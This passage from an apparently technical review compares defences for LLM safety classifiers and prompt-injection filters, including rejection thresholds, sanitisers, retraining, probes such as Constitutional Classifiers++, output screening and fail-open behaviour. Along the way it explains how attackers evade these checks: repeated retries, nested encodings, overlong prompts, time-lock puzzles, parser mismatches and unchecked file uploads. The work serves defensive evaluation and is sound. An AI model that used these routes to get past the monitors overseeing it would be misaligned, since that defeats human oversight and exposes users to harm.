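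To test how rejection would work in practice, Khan and Akhil P mixed the clean items with all the held-out attacks and withheld the model's answers to the 20% of inputs that looked most suspicious. Without rejection, the model was right on 67.7% of the mixture. With the name check, it was right on 79.5% of the inputs it still answered. These figures imply that about four in five of the withheld answers were wrong, compared with about one in three across the whole mixture. When low confidence was used to choose which answers to withhold, about 55% of them were wrong. The check that removes one sentence at a time raised accuracy only to 67.9%, which is hardly better than withholding answers at random.

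The mixture presumably contained far more attacks than clean items, so the gain would be much smaller in ordinary traffic. Even in this favourable case, about one in five of the remaining answers was wrong.

The checks also raised more false alarms on unfamiliar data. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of clean items in four of their six test sets. In the other two, which contained an unfamiliar list of answers and texts in other languages, the same thresholds flagged between 8% and 18% of clean items. An operator who launched such a system in a new country could reject more than three times as many harmless messages as planned.

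In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in detectors much closer to safety classifiers, ones that look for jailbreaks in a chat model's internal signals. They set the threshold of one detector, MTK, on 200 curated prompts, aiming for 5% false alarms. MTK then flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the chat model. The small calibration sample could explain a false alarm rate of up to about 9%, but not rates this high.

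Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate back down to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but MTK then caught far fewer attacks. On Llama 2, its average detection rate across 12 jailbreak families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On Llama 3, it caught only 0.2% of one family, despite an AUROC of 0.918.

MTK compares a prompt with stored examples, so the obvious fix is to add examples of the attack it misses. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 malicious examples with ones resembling the missed family. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other 11 families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered detection of the targeted family from 43.8% to 32.4% and of the others from 47.2% to 9.5%. Updating a rejection system to catch a new attack can therefore make it miss more of the old ones, and the developer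 will notice only by testing every family again.

### When the attacker can retry

The rates so far are averages over fixed strings. Khan and Akhil P also let the attacker try 34 held-out strings and counted an item as lost if any of them worked. The last column of the table gives the success rate the retry formula would predict if the tries were independent.

| Defence | One string | Best of 10 | Best of 34 | 34 independent tries |
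|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2% | 65.3% | 87.0% | nearly 100% |
| Frozen sanitiser | 18.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 99.9% |
| Informed sanitiser | 13.3% | 38.6% | 54.0% | 99% |
| Renamed answers | 20.8% | 64.9% | 92.9% | nearly 100% |
| Retraining | 5.3% | 26.2% | 57.9% | 84% |
| Retraining and informed sanitiser | 2.8% | 14.7% | 34.6% | 62% |

The frozen sanitiser lowered the attacker's success by 22% against a single string, but by only 3% when the attacker could use all 34 strings. Retraining held up better, but the attacker's success still rose from about 5% to 58%.

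The rates would be even higher if the tries were independent, but some items are much harder to attack than others, as in the earlier retry tests. Many of the strings also resemble each other, so if one planted command fails on an item, another will probably fail too. After retraining, no string worked on 42% of the items. On the other 58%, about three of the 34 strings worked on average.

Retries also changed which defence looked better. The informed sanitiser let through more than twice as many single strings as retraining did, but it lost slightly fewer items when the attacker had 34 tries per item. Its failures were concentrated on fewer items, and about eight strings worked on each item it lost. This may be because cleaning turned some of the strings into the same text. The comparison favours the informed sanitiser, however, because it was designed with knowledge of the attack families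 in the test.

Using both defences gave the lowest attack success rates in the study for held-out sentences (2.4%) and for character changes and irrelevant padding (9.1%). With retraining alone, the rates were 4.1% and 16.0%. The two defences helped against different attacks, but even with both in place, an attacker with 34 strings succeeded on more than a third of items.

This attacker always found the best string on the list, which a real attacker might not have the time or feedback to do. But it didn't invent new strings, and a search aimed at a particular defence could do more damage. The strings that worked on the original Laya also tended to work on the fine-tuned version (rank correlation 0.95), so someone could practise on the public model before attacking a private copy. The study didn't test the rejection checks against retries or in front of the retrained models.

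*Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (Kanwat, 2026) reports similar results for an actual safety classifier. Fixed rules stopped every known family of one type of attack but missed about 23% of held-out attacks. Training cut the success rate of held-out attacks from 75% to between 0.8% and 1.6%, but a search guided by the classifier's score still beat the trained version on 47 of 50 items.

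### Detectors of vulnerable code

Language models that check source code for security flaws face a similar threat, because an attacker can change the text of a program without changing what it does. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, tested six such detectors on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They used five types of attack, which altered comments, variable names, code that never runs, and two kinds of instruction to the compiler's preprocessor. They used an automated search to choose altered text that would make the detector call the function harmless.

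The table gives attack success rates against Llama 3.1 8B, the only model the researchers retrained. The rates count only functions that the model had flagged correctly before the attack. The researchers reran the search on the retrained model, which makes this a harder test than the fixed strings in the Laya study.

| What the attacker alters | No defence | Stripping comments and preprocessor instructions | Retraining |
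|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 42.0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Conditional preprocessor blocks | 99.0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| Preprocessor macros | 65.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Variable names | 43.5% | unchanged | 89.6% |
| Code that never runs | 86.7% | unchanged | 68.2% |

Stripping, which cleans by fixed rules, worked perfectly wherever the rules applied because it deleted the only text the attacker could alter. It gave no protection against the other two attacks. A rule can't delete a variable name without breaking the program, just as a text sanitiser can't delete the words of a request.

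Cleaning also changed the verdicts on code that nobody had attacked. With comments and preprocessor instructions removed, Llama 3.1 8B found 8.6% more of the vulnerable functions, but the share of harmless functions it flagged also rose, from 16.8% to 18.0%. Its verdicts had therefore depended partly on text that doesn't affect what the program does. For CodeAstra, a specialised detector, false alarms fell from 70.0% to 63.4%. An operator who adds a cleaning step would need to measure both error rates again and probably choose a new threshold.

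Sun and colleagues also tried a form of randomised smoothing against the attack on variable names. The system made five copies of each function, randomly renamed up to two variables in each, and took a majority vote. The attack's success rate fell by 8.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 2.7 for CodeAstra and 1.6 for StarCoder2, a third detector. The vote probably helped so little because most random renamings left the attacker's chosen name in place.

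Retraining nearly eliminated two of the attacks but doubled the success rate of the attack on variable names, a rise of 46 points. The training data included all five types of attack, so the model had been trained on this one too. The researchers suggest that training shifted the model's decision boundary, making it more sensitive to variable names. The attack's success rate on the original model varied by only about 11 points depending on the set of functions used in the search, far less than the rise after retraining.

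An attacker needs only one method that works, and few of the vulnerable functions that Llama 3.1 8B had flagged stayed flagged under all five attacks: 0.13% before retraining and 3.88% afterwards. Retraining also lowered the share of vulnerable functions that the model caught without any attack, from 31.0% to 24.7%. In the Laya study, by contrast, retraining reduced accuracy only slightly and greatly improved performance against new sentences, but the attacker had a fixed list of strings and could not search for the retrained model's new weaknesses.

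## How can one system combine cleaning, rejection and raw reading?

In the Laya study, retraining and cleaning together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, because each helped against attacks that the other missed. But a system that cleans its inputs has two versions of every message, and it may check one version and answer the other.

### When the classifier and the protected model read different text

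A cleaner may replace a garbled word with a harmless one before the classifier reads the message. If the protected model gets the raw message, it may infer a harmful meaning from the context and answer that request. Cleaning errors can also make the classifier block a question that the protected model would have interpreted correctly.

Some coding agents have a similar problem. They check a command by splitting it into parts with their own parser, then send the original text to the command shell, which may split it differently. *ParseGap* (2026) tests whether commands that pass such a check then change files or start programs in violation of the operator's policy.

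A classifier may also read less of the text than the protected model does. *Prompt Overflow* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many guardrail models inspect only about 512 tokens at a time, so they may never process a long request as a whole. An October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* tells developers to tag outside documents and convert their special characters to codes so that the filter can parse them. If a developer forgets, the filter may fail to parse a document that the model can still read.

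The simplest remedy is to give the cleaned text to both the classifier and the model. If the cleaner has turned a harmful word into a harmless one, the model then answers the harmless question. But cleaning errors also affect the answer, so a model asked about "10⁵" may reply about 105. The remedy therefore suits cautious rules, such as deleting invisible characters from English text, better than a learned rewriter. It also has a theoretical limit. Ball and colleagues show that if a hidden watermark can survive a certain class of edits, an attacker can write harmful prompts that survive any efficient cleaner restricted to those edits. The proof uses a model constructed for the purpose.

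An operator can instead use a classifier that can read inputs as well as the protected model can. But *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) argues that guard models have to run on less computation than the models they protect, which leaves some inputs that only the larger model can read. Ball and colleagues' proof about prompt filters relies on the same difference in computation. It uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. A model with enough time can solve the puzzle and read the request inside, while a much faster filter can't detect that there is a request. A filter as powerful as the model would remove this difference, but it would cost about as much to run, and its developers would have to make sure it was safe too.

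### Classifying both copies

The system can also classify the raw and cleaned copies separately and flag the message if either looks unsafe. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of unsafe messages in raw form and 10% after cleaning, and flags 1% of safe messages in each form. If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses, then

$$\Pr(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}$$

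The same formula gives the share of safe messages that the classifier flags in both forms. Subtracting that share from 2% gives the combined false positive rate. The table assumes the same correlation for misses and false positives.

| Correlation | Unsafe missed | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| 0.6 | 9.2% | 1.4% |

If the errors are independent, the second reading cuts misses from 10% to 2% but doubles false alarms. If their correlation is 0.6, it cuts misses by less than one percentage point and still raises false alarms by 40%. The operator might do as well by reading only the cleaned copy and lowering the threshold until the classifier flagged 1.4% of safe messages. A fair test of a second reading should compare the two options at the same false alarm rate.

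A classifier's verdicts on two similar texts are probably highly correlated. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) gave classifiers that monitor AI agents the same instructions with typos or different wording. For general-purpose models in that role, verdicts changed at most 1.4 percentage points more often than in a control condition. Translation changed them more. But when text is heavily disguised, the classifier may fail completely on the raw copy and succeed on the cleaned one. Detection then depends mostly on the cleaned copy, and the raw copy mainly protects against cleaning errors.

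If a system flags an input whenever any check raises an alarm, adding a check can never cause a miss, but it can't remove a false alarm either. The text scanner for shopping agents in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) follows this rule by taking the most severe verdict from any of its checks. It blocked none of 1,000 ordinary shopping carts, but it blocked 12% of 50 harmless texts chosen for variety, such as developer documentation and policies in Hebrew. With so few texts, the true rate for such material could be anywhere from about 6% to 24%.

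Another option is to trust whichever reading is more confident. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guardrail that does this with one score from a language model's internal activations and another from a separate text encoder. This keeps false alarms from adding up, but it fails when the more confident reading is wrong, and classifiers are often confidently wrong under attack.

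The difference between the raw and cleaned copies can also be a signal. The system can give a small model the raw score, the cleaned score and a count of each kind of change the cleaner made. With invented figures, the disguised weapon request might score 0.20 raw and 0.95 cleaned, with eight look-alike characters replaced. The frozen-program question might score 0.05 raw and 0.10 cleaned, with four typos corrected. The small model can learn from labelled examples that the first pattern is much more suspicious, which preserves evidence of intent that cleaning would otherwise remove.

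The signal can't help if cleaning changes nothing, as with a harmful request inside a fluent story. It may also capture only how an attack is presented. *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (2026) pairs malicious prompts with cleaned versions. In one pair, cleaning removes fake formatting marks but leaves the instruction to send an email.

*UniGuard* (2026) trains a single guardrail on several input formats with a contrastive objective, which usually teaches a model to represent matching examples similarly. Similar training could make a classifier's verdict depend less on whether it reads the raw or the cleaned copy of an input. But a classifier that is less sensitive to the difference between the copies is also less able to use that difference as evidence, so the system would need to count the changes made by cleaning separately.

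### Constitutional Classifiers++

The best-documented combined system in commercial use is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++, which Cunningham and colleagues described in a January 2026 paper. It screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It combines raw reading with escalation, and the paper describes no separate cleaning step.

Its exchange classifier reads the prompt and reply together, which makes coded replies harder to use than they were against Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers. It also helps when attackers scatter a request through harmless material to get it past a prompt classifier, because the request often becomes recognisable once the model starts reassembling it in its reply.

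The final version starts with a linear probe on the protected model's own activations. If $\psi_t$ holds the activations from all layers at token $t$, the probe's estimate that the exchange is harmful is

$$p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(W^\top \psi_t + b)}}$$

where training sets $W$ and $b$. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no cost. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate for Google's Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

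Training averages the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't trigger an alarm. Averaging may also help with typos, since David and colleagues found that most of the disturbance from a typo fades within about ten tokens. Cunningham and colleagues don't test whether it does.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. The combination works well because the probe's errors are less correlated with the classifier's than the errors of two separate text classifiers are with each other. On about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, the combination stopped more attacks than either component did alone. The researchers used the test data to choose the weights for that comparison, but equal weights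 did almost as well.

In the table, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
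| Two text classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system ran for a month on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%. That 0.05% includes any real attacks, so it isn't a measured false positive rate. But since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher.

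Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system. But their own version of the original pair of classifiers refused only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The clearest improvement is that the final system needs less computation.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found an attack that got all eight questions answered at half the normal detail. But only one vulnerability was found in 198,000 attempts, so statistically the true rate could be as high as 0.028 per thousand, which is above the earlier pair's 0.019. The test questions and rewards also changed between systems. Experts outside the bounty programme, using automated tools and a lot of effort, found attacks that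 got every question answered on the version with two text classifiers. The automated search by Zhu, Wang and colleagues also got past Anthropic's deployed classifier, though that may not have been the same version.

Probes also need checks for false alarms. Anthropic's probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) suggests controls for probes that look for planted instructions. A probe that flags harmless text formatted like an attack is reacting to the formatting, and one that flags an ordinary document where an attack would appear is reacting to the document's position in the conversation.

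OpenAI also uses two stages, but according to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage is a fast classifier that only checks whether the content is about a topic such as biology. An attacker therefore has to disguise the topic as well as the intent to avoid the second stage, which uses more compute.

### Screening the reply

A classifier that reads the chatbot's reply can avoid much of the corruption in the prompt. A chatbot that receives "how do i kil a procces thats frozn" will normally answer in standard English, and one that decodes a disguised weapon request will often answer in plain language too. In these cases, the classifier doesn't need to be as good as the chatbot at reading corrupted text.

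This advantage disappears if the sender asks for a disguised reply. Disguise makes the model's answers less accurate, but the size of the drop varies a lot. In Cunningham and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, two attacks that split up the request and disguised the reply lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. Even without a disguise, rewording a reply can change the classifier's verdict. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reduced such changes in several families of guardrails by training them on paraphrases of the same reply, with no loss of accuracy.

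Output screening works best when the operator knows exactly what to look for. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched replies for a list of known secrets allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. Operators have no such list for harmful advice. Ball and colleagues prove that for some definitions of harm, no efficient output filter can separate harmful replies from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. As an example of harm that is hard to recognise, they describe a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain customers.

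Timing is another difficulty. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that guardrails that judge a reply token by token often block sensitive but harmless content and become less reliable under attack. The user may also have read part of a harmful answer before the guardrail blocks it. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, the service in streaming mode sends each segment as it is completed until it detects content it should filter.

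*Safe responses matter* (2026) uses the protected model's activations to detect whether its reply is harmful, so that the system doesn't refuse a prompt merely because it sounds dangerous. It trains a classifier for each layer, keeps those that score above 0.9 on a safety measure, and releases the reply if more than half of the remaining classifiers classify it as safe.

An agent can do harm through an action rather than a reply, so the check has to come before the action. Anthropic describes two layers of checks in the automatic mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. A probe scans incoming files and web pages, and if one looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe adds a warning instead of blocking the material. A separate classifier then judges each action before it runs. In a test commissioned by Anthropic and quoted on Willison's blog, none of 720 attempts to plant instructions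 succeeded. The attempts covered only 72 scenarios, so attacks could still succeed in up to about 4% of similar scenarios.

### Cleaning retrieved web pages

Retrieved web pages are well suited to cleaning for every reader, because the system can clean a page before storing or using it. Guo and Wei (2026) tested this in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* on 6,200 pages modelled on social media, with instructions hidden in five kinds of places. They measured whether a language model followed the instructions, not whether a safety classifier detected them.

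Sanitising removed hidden parts of the page, and normalising applied Unicode NFKC and deleted invisible characters. For attribution, the model had to cite a retrieved passage for every sentence, and the system regenerated any sentence without a citation. The table gives attack success rates for three of the hiding places and the average for all five.

| Where the instruction was | No defence | Sanitised | Normalised | All three defences |
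|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% | 5.0% |
| Image descriptions | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 4.8% |
| Invisible characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Average of all five | 24.9% | 13.1% | 21.3% | 4.7% |

Each cleaning step worked almost only on the hiding places it was designed for. Judging by their separate effects, the two together would leave a little under 10% of attacks working, so attribution probably accounts for the rest of the drop to 4.7%. About half of the attacks that still succeeded used plainly visible instructions, which neither step removes. Attribution was the most effective defence against these visible instructions.

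On 2,350 real web pages, attacks adapted to get around all three defences succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for fixed attacks. The attackers didn't know the system's full prompts, so better-informed attackers might succeed more often. Sanitising added only about 3% to the response time and normalising less than 0.5%. Together they lowered the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points.

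### Decoding more than once

Some cleaners also decode text before checking it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes one that standardises Unicode characters, collapses whitespace and decodes common encodings, then looks for known attack phrases. If the sender has encoded the message twice, one round of decoding leaves it unreadable.

Louck and colleagues recommend applying every decoder repeatedly until the text stops changing, and rescanning it at each level. Their scanner recognised look-alike, full-width and invisible characters, but missed instructions in two common encodings. They didn't test nested encodings, so the recommendation is based on engineering reasoning rather than test results.

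Scanning at every level matters because a decoder can damage text that wasn't encoded. An ordinary string of letters and digits may be valid in some encoding, and decoding it produces nonsense. If the classifier saw only the final version, a sender might be able to make the decoder turn a readable request into gibberish before the check. But each level scanned also adds another chance of a false alarm, as with the two copies earlier.

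The decoding loop needs limits on the number of rounds and the size of the decoded message. Common text encodings make a message longer, so undoing them shortens it and the loop soon ends. But decompression can turn a short message into an enormous one. A message that reaches a limit is a reasonable candidate for rejection, since few people have an innocent reason to send text under many layers of encoding.

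### When a check fails or times out

Every extra step can break or run too slowly. When this happens, some developers' systems let the message through (failing open) and others block it (failing closed).

Microsoft's filter fails open, so if it is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering. The response then contains an error message that the developer's program has to look for. OpenAI's Guardrails software also lets the request continue by default, but an optional strict mode raises an error instead. Without strict mode, a check that couldn't run returns a result of no violation. A separate field records the failure, so a program that reads only the verdict will treat the failed check as a pass.

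Claude Code's automatic mode apparently fails closed. According to the blogger finisky, in *Inside Claude Code's YOLO Classifier*, it blocks the action if the classifier times out, returns an error or returns output that the program can't parse. The user can then approve the action by hand, so blocking is much less of a problem than it would be in a chatbot. But users have to approve actions often when the classifier is unreliable.

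The right choice depends partly on why the check failed. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, as assumed earlier, failing open does less harm when fewer than about 1% of the affected messages are harmful. In a general outage, the affected messages are ordinary traffic, and the harmful share is probably well below 1%. But if the check fails only on certain messages, such as very long or heavily encoded ones, attackers can send those deliberately and push the share above 1%.

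If the cleaner fails, the classifier can still read the raw copy, perhaps with a lower threshold. If the classifier fails too, the system can reject the message. The operator should test these fallbacks by deliberately slowing or disabling each component, because Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs can be as effective for attackers as jailbreaks. Some material may also bypass the checks altogether. API7, which sells software for routing requests to AI models, says in its documentation that its guardrails don't check uploads through its file interface, however they are set to handle failures.
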